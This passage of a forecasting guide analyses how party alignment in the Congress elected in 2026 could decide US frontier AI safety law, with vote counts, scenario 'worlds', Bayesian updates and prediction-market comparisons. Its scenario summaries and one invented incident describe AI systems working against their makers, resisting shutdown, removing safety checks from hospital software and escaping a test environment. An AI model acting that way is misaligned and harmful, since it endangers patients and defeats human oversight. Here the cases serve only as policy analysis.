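| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 (25%) | 17 (39%) |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 (18%) | 57 (33%) |
| Approve a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 11 (25%) | 17 (39%) |

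The December count left three House seats unassigned. If Democrats win all three, they will need 28 House Republicans, not 31, to override a veto.

These numbers also help predict how strict a law could be. Suppose someone ranked the 44 Republican senators from most to least willing to support a frontier safety bill. If Trump agreed to sign it and every Democrat backed it, the sponsors would have to satisfy the fourth senator on the list. If he refused, they would have to satisfy the eleventh, who would probably demand a weaker bill. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than its supporters can pass it.

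Democrats could use their majority to abolish the 60-vote requirement, but they would gain little before January 2029 because Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

A treaty is different because the president decides whether to negotiate one and send it to the Senate. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 to 5 in 1988, and Barack Obama's arms treaty with Russia by 71 to 26 in 2010. These votes fit the idea that Republican senators accept arms control more easily from a Republican president, though two treaties are too few to establish a rule. Presidents can also make international agreements without the Senate, but their successors can abandon these more easily.

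Democrats won't need Republican votes to investigate because they will chair every committee. Incoming chairs have promised inquiries into AI companies, chip sales and data centers, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work.

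### Whether division means deadlock

If the parties divide over AI safety, Congress may still pass laws on it. The best general evidence comes from *Non-Party Government*, in which the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and how successfully majority parties passed their agendas. Of 254 priorities over 30 years, majority parties clearly achieved only 10, or 4%, without support from the minority party's members and top leaders, according to the University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules Maybe Not*. Lawmaking still generally requires support from both parties and receives it, according to LegBranch's summary of the research, *Congress May Be More Bipartisan Than You Think*.

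The 4% figure understates how often the majority wins when the minority party opposes it, because the 254 priorities include some that both parties supported. If the minority had opposed 100 of them, for example, the majority would have won 10% of those. The research is still good reason to expect that a frontier safety law will need votes from both parties.

There are a few important exceptions. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without a Republican vote, and did so again in 2022 with a large package of climate spending, long after the parties had divided on climate. Republicans passed their 2017 tax law with no Democratic votes. In all three cases, the president's party controlled both chambers. No president's party will do so again before January 2029, because Trump will face a Democratic Congress for the rest of his term.

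A party that won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 could legislate alone, but safety rules would be harder to pass that way than climate spending. The 2017 tax law and the 2022 climate law passed through budget reconciliation, which is limited to budget matters. Money for federal testing would qualify, but a requirement to hire an independent auditor probably would not, unless Congress made it a condition of receiving federal money.

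If the parties divide, the states also remain free to act. A bill to override their laws would need the same 60 Senate votes as a safety bill, so a divided Congress would probably pass neither. State legislatures would then likely keep adding rules while Congress stayed deadlocked. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more states in November 2026.

That body of law could differ greatly from state to state. A survey of local officials, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), found that Democrats and Republicans saw the risks of AI similarly but differed in their support for specific rules, and suggested that this difference could make state policy more fragmented. However, overall support for regulation rose from 55% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and the partisan gap narrowed. The data are several years old and cover local officials, so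 they are weak evidence of how state legislators would vote in 2027.

### The shared-concern world

A federal frontier law is most likely in the shared-concern world, but majority support among both parties' senators doesn't guarantee it. If 29 of the 56 Democratic senators and 23 of the 44 Republicans supported the bill, it would have 52 votes, eight short of the 60 needed to end debate. With 50 Democrats and 26 Republicans, it would have 76, more than enough to override a veto in the Senate.

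The parties would probably bargain mainly over state law. Republicans and the industry would want one national rule in return for accepting federal duties, while many Democrats would insist on floor preemption, which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. Most likely, federal law would replace state law on a short list of subjects and leave the rest to the states. A scenario that assumes only that Congress passes a safety law is incomplete, because a weak federal law that replaces strong state laws could reduce protection.

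Funding for federal testing would be relatively secure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead his proposed testing process, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wants it to write standards for the secure use of AI agents. Congress can give an agency new duties without funding them, so a scenario should state both the center's powers and its budget.

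If a serious incident occurred, the government could already have the power to act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model, and under a bill that Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, the secretary of homeland security could order AI systems shut down after certain catastrophes. An international agreement would be possible but harder. Some senators who support domestic rules would doubt that China would comply with a treaty, and losing a few of their votes could leave the treaty short of 67.

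### The divided-parties world

When Democrats favor rules and Republicans oppose them, a frontier bill can fail in two ways. If three or fewer Republican senators support it, it can't reach a final Senate vote. If four to ten support it, it can pass both chambers, but Trump can veto it and the Senate won't have the votes to override him. A veto would do more damage to future cooperation, because it would be a very clear signal of where the Republican Party stands on AI safety laws.

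Congress would leave state rules in place, but the administration's task force could challenge them in court, and federal agencies could withhold money from states. Developers might still follow the strictest large state's rules nationwide, because managing the same model differently in every state is expensive.

Democrats would have more influence over the testing center's budget than over its work. They could add money for it to annual spending bills, which both sides need in order to keep the government open. But the administration would choose the center's leaders and decide which models they tested, so a larger budget would not ensure independent testing.

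An international agreement could be easier to approve than a domestic law. If Trump negotiated one, many Republican senators might follow him, and most Democrats might already favor it. If he did not want an agreement, a Democratic Congress could do little more than hold hearings.

In the reversed scenario, Republicans support binding rules and Democrats oppose them. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* argues that one party's actions can dictate the other's position, which is a reason to take this scenario seriously even though it may seem strange after the 2026 campaign. Trump could demand government approval of new models on national security grounds, and Democrats could see this as an attempt to control AI companies or punish those that defied him. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, Democratic support for a safety review was lower when the question mentioned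 White House officials, which hints at such a reaction.

Even if every Republican in Congress voted in favor, the party would need 16 Democratic senators and 45 Democratic representatives to pass its own rules in 2027 or 2028. Without those votes, Trump would have to rely on executive orders, which the next president could revoke on the first day in office, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI testing.

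### The internal-split world

In the clearest internal-split scenario, both parties are divided. If 45% of Democratic senators and 40% of Republican senators supported a safety bill, it would have 43 votes and fail. But the category also includes cases where one party is united and the other is split. If 90% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans supported the bill, it would have 68 votes, enough for the Senate to override a veto. A scenario writer therefore has to state how large each faction is.

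Parts of this scenario are already visible. Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Elizabeth Warren have warned about AI, as have Republican senator Josh Hawley and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox. They have mostly remained at the edges of the debate, according to AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down*. Quartz's *Potential Democratic and Republican candidates are beginning to stake out positions* reports that among possible 2028 presidential candidates, Republicans have been more united behind a hands-off approach while Democrats have disagreed more, so the parties may not be equally split.

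Party leaders might keep a broad bill on frontier AI off the floor to avoid exposing the split. Narrower measures, such as liability for hacking by AI agents, which Hawley and Murphy already support together, would have a better chance.

State laws could be most at risk if both parties split internally. Business-minded Republicans and Democrats might form a coalition for a national standard with light requirements. Thirty senators from each party could end debate in the Senate, and Trump would probably sign the bill. If the parties instead divided against each other, Democrats could block it.

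The testing center would probably get about the same money as the year before, since Congress tends to extend existing budgets when members can't agree on new ones. A serious incident might strengthen whichever faction already had a bill ready. Members could change their minds with less political risk because neither party would have a fixed position to defend. A treaty would be unlikely to be ratified, since its supporters would have to win large majorities of both factions.

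### The speed-consensus world

Democrats and Republicans can also agree that the greatest danger is losing to China. They might then pass laws to speed up construction, restrict chip exports and prevent states from slowing developers down, while imposing few duties on developers in return. The push for tighter chip limits in late 2026 shows how quickly support can grow in both parties when the subject is China. Lau and colleagues report that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive added to the push, and that lawmakers circulated a version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

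The testing center could grow in this scenario, but it would probably concentrate on foreign models and on threats such as cyberattacks. Officials might treat a serious incident mainly as a security breach and keep the details secret. An agreement with China to slow development would be least likely in this scenario, though an agreement with allies to protect chips and models would be quite plausible.

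Voters could make this world unstable. A Heatmap News poll cited in Penta Group's *Both Parties Agree on AI Just Not Why* found that 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans support a national moratorium on data centers. If the leaders of both parties ignored those voters, primary challengers could appeal to them. Axios' *Everything converges in 2028* (2026) predicts that both parties will have anti-AI candidates in the 2028 election. Such candidates could turn a speed-consensus world into an internal-split one.

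### Why bipartisan agreement can be unsafe

The shared-concern and speed-consensus worlds are both bipartisan, so bipartisan support for a measure does not indicate what the measure does. An 85–15 vote could impose independent audits on developers or cancel every state law that requires them.

Even a consensus in favor of safety could produce weak rules, because each additional supporter can ask for a concession. Penta Group, a consultancy, calls some existing alliances on AI "coalitions of convenience" that could break up when members move from disclosure to enforcement. This is plausible. A legislator who wants to inform the public and one who wants to stop dangerous models can both vote to require published safety plans, but they may disagree about whether the government should have the power to suspend a model.

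In the states, however, bipartisan support hasn't been the main reason for weak rules. Democrats in California and New York narrowed their rules even though they didn't need Republican votes, which AllSides blames on pressure from technology donors. Illinois's stricter law passed almost unanimously. Congress has also passed strong safety laws by consensus. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, both chambers voted unanimously to require drugmakers to prove that new drugs worked.

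A more serious danger is that when the parties agree, neither has much reason to ask hard questions. In August 1964, Congress authorized military force in Vietnam by 416 to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate, partly because of a reported attack that almost certainly never happened. An opposition party has an interest in finding such errors. If leaders of both parties had approved the military's use of an AI model, neither party would gain much from investigating the model's failures.

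Opposition has a drawback too, because a party that benefits from exposing failures may exaggerate them. A scenario can represent both effects by specifying who has the power to demand a company's records, and whether that person would gain or lose politically from publishing their contents.

### How published scenarios treat the parties

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent scenario, refers to the American parties only in passing and names neither. It describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It explains in a note that Congress is too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president to stop the company, and its account of late 2026 doesn't mention the midterm elections.

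Party politics comes up briefly in the scenario in October 2027, after someone leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. Many legislators, "especially those in the opposition party", then call stopping AI their top priority. That resembles the early stage of a scenario in which the parties divide. But Congress only issues subpoenas and, in one of the two endings, pays displaced workers. A committee of company and government representatives decides what to do with the model, voting 6 to 4 in both endings, to keep using it in one and to slow down in the other.

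The ending in which the race continues includes an example of harmful consensus. By December 2027 politics has become "friendlier and less partisan", while a hostile AI system is advising many of the most powerful officials. According to the narrative, that was probably the last month when people could have kept control of their future.

The other ending covers the 2028 election. The vice president is trailing badly in March and campaigns on having prevented dangerous superintelligence. All the candidates promise some mix of beating China and staying safe, so voters see little difference between them. In July the United States and China agree on a treaty, and by September the vice president leads by five points. His opponent wants Congress, rather than an unelected committee, to control the most advanced AI. The vice president answers that Congress is too slow, and he wins easily.

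This is a plausible story about a president's party getting credit for peace, but it never mentions a Senate vote on the treaty, the step at which party would matter most. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest that the White House could help OpenBrain by overriding state laws, though that would probably require Congress.

The AI Futures Project later explored a race between several companies in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). The two main changes are the number of leading companies and whether the dangerous model resists being shut down. In mid-2027, an AI system removes a safety check from hospital software and four patients die. Congress then passes a long-debated bill that requires developers to give their models to the Department of Energy for testing and authorizes $1.5 billion for safety research. The scenario doesn't specify how either party votes. In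 the Congress elected in 2026, the bill would need the votes of at least four Republican senators and either Trump's signature or a successful override, so the scenario implicitly assumes something close to shared concern.

The AI Futures Project's later proposal, Plan A, calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and requiring more transparency from AI companies, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the plan depends on joint regulation with China, proposed by a hypothetical "wise statesman president." The president would need the votes of 67 senators if the agreement took the form of a treaty.

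*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is. American party alignment isn't one of the dimensions, but a writer could add it by asking how each scenario would unfold under different Congresses.

Forecasts of American politics come closer to treating party as a variable. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, contrasts two explanations of how the parties sorted in the past. If leaders drove the process, AI will become whatever partisan issue they choose to make it. If voters' own ideologies drove it, people will divide over AI according to their existing commitments, whoever leads the parties. The reversed divided-parties world is possible under the first explanation but unlikely under the second, because conservatives generally distrust regulation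 of business.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. AI would have to become much more important to voters than it was in 2026, when almost nobody named it as the main reason for their vote. Even if he is right, the candidates could either divide over safety rules or compete to sound equally strict.

### One incident in two worlds

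In this invented scenario, an AI agent escapes from a leading American developer's test environment in March 2027 and spreads through a medical software supplier. It disables systems at hospitals in nine states for five days, killing or seriously injuring more than 50 patients. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would count this as a catastrophe, but Congress has not yet passed their bill, and Trump still prefers voluntary measures.

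The facts, the president and the size of each party are the same in both columns. Only the legislators' positions differ.

| Time after the incident | Shared-concern world | Divided-parties world |
|---|---|---|
| First week | The company withdraws the model. Leaders of both parties call for binding rules. | The company withdraws the model. Democratic leaders blame Trump's voluntary approach, and Republican leaders blame the supplier's poor security. |
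| Months 1 to 3 | Committee chairs and senior Republicans request the company's records together and publish one report. | Democratic chairs issue subpoenas. The two parties publish conflicting reports. |
| Months 4 to 6 | The Senate passes a frontier bill with 52 Democrats and 30 Republicans in favor. | The Senate passes a similar bill with 56 Democrats and 6 Republicans in favor. |
| Months 7 to 9 | Trump signs the bill, because Congress could override a veto. | Trump vetoes the bill. The Senate falls five votes short of overriding him. |
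| Months 10 to 12 | Officials start writing detailed rules. Federal law replaces state laws on audits and incident reports. | A spending deal gives the testing center more money. Three more states pass frontier laws. |

The two worlds look most alike in the first week. In both, the company acts on its own because no federal law yet lets officials suspend a model. Lau and colleagues report that members of the House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plan to act as a rapid-response body, using contacts in industry, government and intelligence to establish what went wrong. If the caucus could give Democrats and Republicans the same account of the cause before their leaders took sides, the parties would find it harder to tell conflicting stories. In the divided-parties world, however, the caucus's Republican members might hesitate to contradict their leaders.

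The Senate passes a bill in both scenarios, so the number of bills passed in the first six months would be a misleading measure. The decisive difference is the number of Republican votes, which is 30 in one scenario and 6 in the other. Calling both votes "bipartisan" would be correct but would not explain why only one bill became law.

After a year in the shared-concern world, the federal government can suspend dangerous models, which would help in a second emergency. Audits may be weaker than Illinois would have required, if the 30 Republicans demanded uniform rules in return for their votes. In the divided-parties world, the Illinois audit law still stands and more states have joined in, but the federal government cannot order a company to stop using a dangerous model. The shared-concern world is probably safer against a fast-moving threat, but the two worlds are closer on slower problems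 that a strict auditor might catch.

The incident could also change the parties' positions. In the divided-parties column, votes from five more Republican senators would have saved the bill, provided the House also voted to override the veto, and pressure from families in their states might have changed their minds. Trump might have decided that a safety law was good politics, and many Republicans would probably then have followed him. Or he might have seized control of the company's computers under emergency powers, and Democrats might have objected. A scenario writer should therefore run the example once with the parties' positions fixed, to see the effect of party alignment, and again with leaders free to change sides during the first week.

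## Assigning probabilities and choosing signposts

Nobody yet knows which of these worlds Congress will be in. A forecaster can still estimate the chance of a federal frontier law in each world, weight each estimate by how likely that world is, and add up the results to get an overall chance. The weights change when something happens that was more likely in one world than in another.

### Fixing the outcome and the date

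The outcome has to be specific enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it had happened. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* is a useful model. The answer would count as a yes only if both chambers passed a bill that explicitly regulated AI, and the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto.

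In the example below, the outcome is a federal statute, enacted by 20 January 2029, that puts at least one enforceable duty on developers of frontier models, such as testing, an independent audit or incident reporting. Executive orders, voluntary agreements and limits on chip exports don't count. The deadline is the end of Trump's term, about two weeks after the outgoing Congress ends, so that a bill he signs after Congress adjourns still counts.

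Some cases would be hard to judge without such a definition. A news item on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. Such a request can delay a model as much as a law would, but it creates no legal duty, so the next company can refuse.

### Combining the worlds

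The numbers in this example are illustrative. For simplicity, it uses only three worlds. A real forecast should also include the speed-consensus world and the reversed version of the divided-parties world. Each world describes how the parties would vote on a broad frontier bill at the end of 2028, whether or not Congress holds that vote.

| World | Probability | Chance of a law in that world | Probability × chance |
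|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-concern | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| Divided-parties | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.040 |
| Internal-split | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.290 |

The overall chance of a law is therefore 29%. The chance is only 50% in the shared-concern world because the parties could spend two years bargaining over state law. It is above zero in the divided-parties world because four Republican senators and a change of mind by Trump would be enough to pass a law.

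Moving 10 points of probability from the divided-parties world to the shared-concern world raises the forecast by only 4 points, to 33%. Raising the chance of a law in the shared-concern world from 0.5 to 0.7 instead adds 7 points. A forecaster could therefore learn more by studying how Congress would settle the dispute over state law than by refining her estimate of how the parties will line up.

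### Updating after a vote

Suppose that by the end of 2027 most House Republicans vote for mandatory testing of frontier models. An illustrative probability for this is 0.5 in the shared-concern world, and no higher because leaders might never schedule a vote. It is 0.2 in the internal-split world. In the divided-parties world it is 0.05 rather than zero, because Republicans might accept a narrow testing bill but reject broader duties.

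Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each world. The forecaster multiplies its old probability by the chance of the vote in that world, then divides by the total for all three:

P(world | vote) = P(world) × P(vote | world) / P(vote)

| World | Old probability | Chance of the vote | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-concern | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.71 |
| Divided-parties | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.08 |
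| Internal-split | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.245 | 1.00 before rounding |

With the new probabilities, the chance of a law is 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.3, or about 43%.

The vote is ten times as likely in the shared-concern world as in the divided-parties world, so it is strong evidence for the first over the second. It is only two and a half times as likely in the shared-concern world as in the internal-split world, so it is weaker evidence for distinguishing those two.

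If 2027 ends without such a vote, the forecaster should update in the other direction. The probabilities of the three worlds become 0.23, 0.50 and 0.26, and the chance of a law falls to 25%. The drop is small because the vote was unlikely to begin with. People often forget to make this update because no event prompts it.

### What the update assumes

The calculation assumes that the vote matters only because of what it reveals about the worlds. Within each world, the chance of a law is the same with or without the vote:

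P(law | world, vote) = P(law | world)

This assumption probably fails, because a House vote is a step toward a law. If most members of both parties voted for testing, the bill would have passed the House and would need only the approval of the Senate and Trump. Under the assumption, however, no evidence about the parties could raise the forecast above 50%, the chance in the most favorable world. If the vote raised the chances within the worlds to 65%, 20% and 45%, the forecast would be 57% rather than 43%.

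The forecast could also be too high. House members sometimes vote for a popular bill because they expect the Senate to stop it. If they did so here, the chances of a law in the three worlds might fall to 0.4, 0.05 and 0.2, and the forecast would be 33%. The remedy is to re-estimate those chances after the vote, using what is known about the bill's prospects in the Senate.

### Six signposts

A good signpost is an event that is much more likely in one world than in another. Democratic states passing more AI laws would be a poor one. In 2026 Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law that the technology industry had asked him to veto, according to Broadband Breakfast. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado's Democratic governor replaced his state's AI act with a weaker one that year. Both could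 easily have happened in any of the three worlds.

The thresholds below are judgments, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others if she fixed them in advance. The thresholds that count only Republicans are based on the assumption that most Democrats support binding rules.

| Signpost and deadline | Toward shared-concern | Toward divided-parties | Toward internal-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap on Pew's "more concerned than excited" question, 2027 survey | Within 5 points of zero | 10 points or more | Within 5 points of zero |
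| House Republicans sponsoring a bill with enforceable frontier duties, by 31 December 2027 | 30 or more | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 29 |
| Recorded vote on preemption alone, by 30 June 2028 | No clear reading | At least 80% of Republicans for and 80% of Democrats against | At least 30% of each party on each side |
| Republican-controlled states enacting frontier safety laws, by 31 December 2027 | Three or more | None | One or two |
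| Positions of presidential candidates polling at 10% or more, on 15 January 2028 | Most in both parties back an enforceable duty | Most Democrats back one and no Republican does | Leading candidates of the same party disagree |
| Republican senators backing a binding bill, 90 days after the next major incident | 15 or more | Three or fewer | Four to 14 |

The Pew question is useful because its wording has not changed since 2022. The gap between the parties was 1 point in June 2025. With a sample as large as the 3,488 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in June 2026, the gap's margin of error would be about ±4 points, so a 10-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the question measures worry about AI in daily life, and Democrats could become more worried simply because they distrust the president overseeing AI. The question also can't distinguish the shared-concern world from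 the internal-split world, and Pew might not publish the result by party.

The count of Republican sponsors will restart at zero in January 2027, so a low number that spring will mean little. If Trahan and Obernolte introduce rival bills, the forecaster should count the Republicans who sponsor either one, counting each person once. Otherwise a dispute over state law could look like a collapse in Republican support for safety rules. The count can also overstate support, since members risk little by sponsoring a bill.

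A vote on preemption would help distinguish the divided-parties world from the internal-split world. It would provide little evidence for or against the shared-concern world, where Republicans and Democrats could agree on audits and still disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. A vote should not count as evidence if the losing side's leaders gave up beforehand, or if preemption was only one part of a large package.

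Utah may provide the first evidence from a Republican state. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, who withdrew his bill in 2026, plans to bring it back in the coming session. It would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect employees who disclose problems. If it fails again, the reason might be White House pressure, even if most of Utah's legislators like the bill. Some Republicans may also prefer federal action, as Fiefia himself does for catastrophic risks that cross state lines. State laws on children's chatbots or deepfakes should not count toward the threshold.

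Presidential candidates can attack AI companies without supporting any safety rule, so this signpost should count only candidates who have named a duty that the government would enforce, in a written plan or a recorded answer. It could still mislead if a candidate at 10% in January dropped out in February. The nominees' positions will matter more, but waiting for them will leave less time before the deadline.

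For the last signpost, a major incident could be defined as one where a federal agency finds that an AI system killed someone or caused at least $100 million in damage. The 90-day wait matters because politicians of both parties tend to sound alike in the first week. Strong statements may also lead to weak measures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually capable at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Yet the executive order that followed in June set up only voluntary reviews. Even after autonomous cyberattacks that year, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of a safety law before the November election as remote. Only support for a specific binding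 bill should therefore count.

These signposts also let the forecaster check her judgment. Whether or not a law passes by January 2029, that one result can't show whether 29% was a good forecast. If she writes down a probability for each signpost, she will have several results to compare with her forecasts long before then.

### Forecasts of federal AI legislation

The closest match to the worked example is a question on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast public events. The question is whether certain AI systems will have to be evaluated for global catastrophic risk by accredited bodies. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) gives the full wording and a forecast of 35% in August 2025. The forecast was 25% by October, according to a page by the Metaculus user sandman (2025), and back at 35% on 5 June 2026, with 167 forecasters, according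 to Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*.

People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, where a contract that pays $1 for a yes and costs 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* reproduces Polymarket's rules, and Kalshi's *AILEGISLATION* sets out that exchange's general terms. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* lists a Kalshi price for 2026. There is also a play-money market on overriding state law, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*

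| Site | Deadline | What counts as yes | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Before 20 January 2029 | A federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models | 35%, 5 June 2026 |
| Metaculus | Before 2035 | Mandatory evaluation of certain AI systems for global catastrophic risk, by accredited bodies | 45%, 5 June 2026 |
| Metaculus | End of 2026 | A federal law or executive order with at least one new AI safety requirement for a private developer or deployer | 21%, 26 July 2026 |
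| Polymarket, in ClearMarket | End of 2026 | A federal law that forbids creating or releasing specific AI systems, limits how they are trained, bars certain uses or requires human oversight | 9%, 3 June 2026 |
| Kalshi, in Solflare | 1 January 2027 | A federal law that forbids language-model products, limits their training or uses, or restricts trade in them with other countries | 32%, March 2026 |
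| Manifold | 3 January 2027 | A federal law that specifically overrides at least some state AI rules, or penalizes states for having them; executive orders don't count | 38%, November 2025 |

All these values predate the November election, so anyone using them should look up the current ones. None of the questions is about what positions the parties will take on AI safety, and no major forecasting platform appears to have a live question on that.

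The 35% and the illustrative 29% measure different things. The Metaculus question also counts regulations and executive orders, so Trump could resolve it without Congress. If its forecasters gave that possibility much weight, their estimate for a statute alone would be well below 35%.

The Polymarket and Kalshi questions are further from AI safety than their titles suggest. The FRONTIER Act's main duties, such as audits and incident reports, do not ban a model or limit its training or use, so if the bill became law, traders might have to argue over whether its emergency orders were enough for a yes. Under Kalshi's terms, a ban on exporting AI software to one country would count even if it made no model safer. Limits on exporting chips probably would not count, because chips are not language-model products.

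Small trades can also move these prices. Polymarket's price fell from about 30% in mid-May 2026, according to Orrery, a site that tracks the market, to 9% on 3 June. Orrery's *The market moved* records a 7-point fall in one day on a trading volume of $151.51. On Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, traders gave a safety law a 69% chance before 2029 and a 66% chance before 2030. These estimates are inconsistent, since any law in force before 2029 would also meet the later deadline.

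Traders have overestimated the chance of federal AI regulation before. Kalshi's 2025 contract on it cost 25 cents at one point, according to Kalshi's *AI regulation becomes federal law this year?*, but only 1 cent by December, according to Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May, but that law punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and it did not count as regulating AI models.

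A forecast can fall without any bad news, because less time remains before its deadline. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, which uses the Metaculus terms for 2026, was at 37% in January and 26% in May, and Metaculus was at 21% in late July. If a law or order were equally likely to come at any time, a 37% chance in January would fall to about 25% by mid-May and 18% by late July. By the same arithmetic, the 29% in the worked example would fall to about 16% by January 2028 if nothing happened. A smaller drop would make more sense, because Congress often passes major bills near the end of its two-year term.

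Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December 2026, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed in that time. Matt Schruers, who speaks for the technology industry, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. All three have a stake in the outcome. Even if no law passes within the year, one could still pass in 2028.

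### Common errors

The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium in 2025 is only weak evidence for the shared-concern world, because a lopsided result was likely in any world once Cruz had abandoned the moratorium. If the probability of such a result was 0.9 in the shared-concern world, 0.7 in the divided-parties world and 0.8 in the internal-split world, the vote would raise the probability of the shared-concern world only from 0.35 to 0.40.

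A forecaster can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she puts the probability of the shared-concern world at 0.71 after the House votes for mandatory testing, and then learns that 30 Republicans have sponsored the bill. If she treats the sponsorship as separate evidence, with a probability of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in the three worlds, her probability for the shared-concern world rises to 0.86. But most of those sponsors probably also voted for the bill. Given the vote, the probability of 30 Republican sponsors might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 in the three worlds, and her probability for the shared-concern world would rise only to 0.73.

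The 2026 election makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Democratic gains in the House, the Senate and the governorships partly reflect one national swing against Trump's party, so they are not three separate signs of how voters feel about AI. A forecaster can also double-count by adopting a probability from Metaculus or Polymarket and then updating on a vote that the site's users had already taken into account.

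Opposition to data centers is the easiest evidence to misuse because there is so much of it. Crowell & Moring cite the 56% exit poll figure and the ballot measures against data centers as evidence that concerns about AI played a major role in the midterms. Both are reasons to expect bills on electricity costs and construction. But Republican voters could oppose a local data center in all three worlds, and if they are about equally likely to do so in each, their opposition should not change the forecast for a frontier law.

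The two causes sometimes overlap. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, won a House seat after a campaign centered on local data centers, and he also called for a pause on AI development. Butler thinks voters increasingly see AI, surveillance and data centers as connected. A pollster could test whether this is true of Republicans by asking the same people about a local data center and about mandatory testing of frontier models, then checking whether Republicans who oppose the data center are more likely to support the testing.
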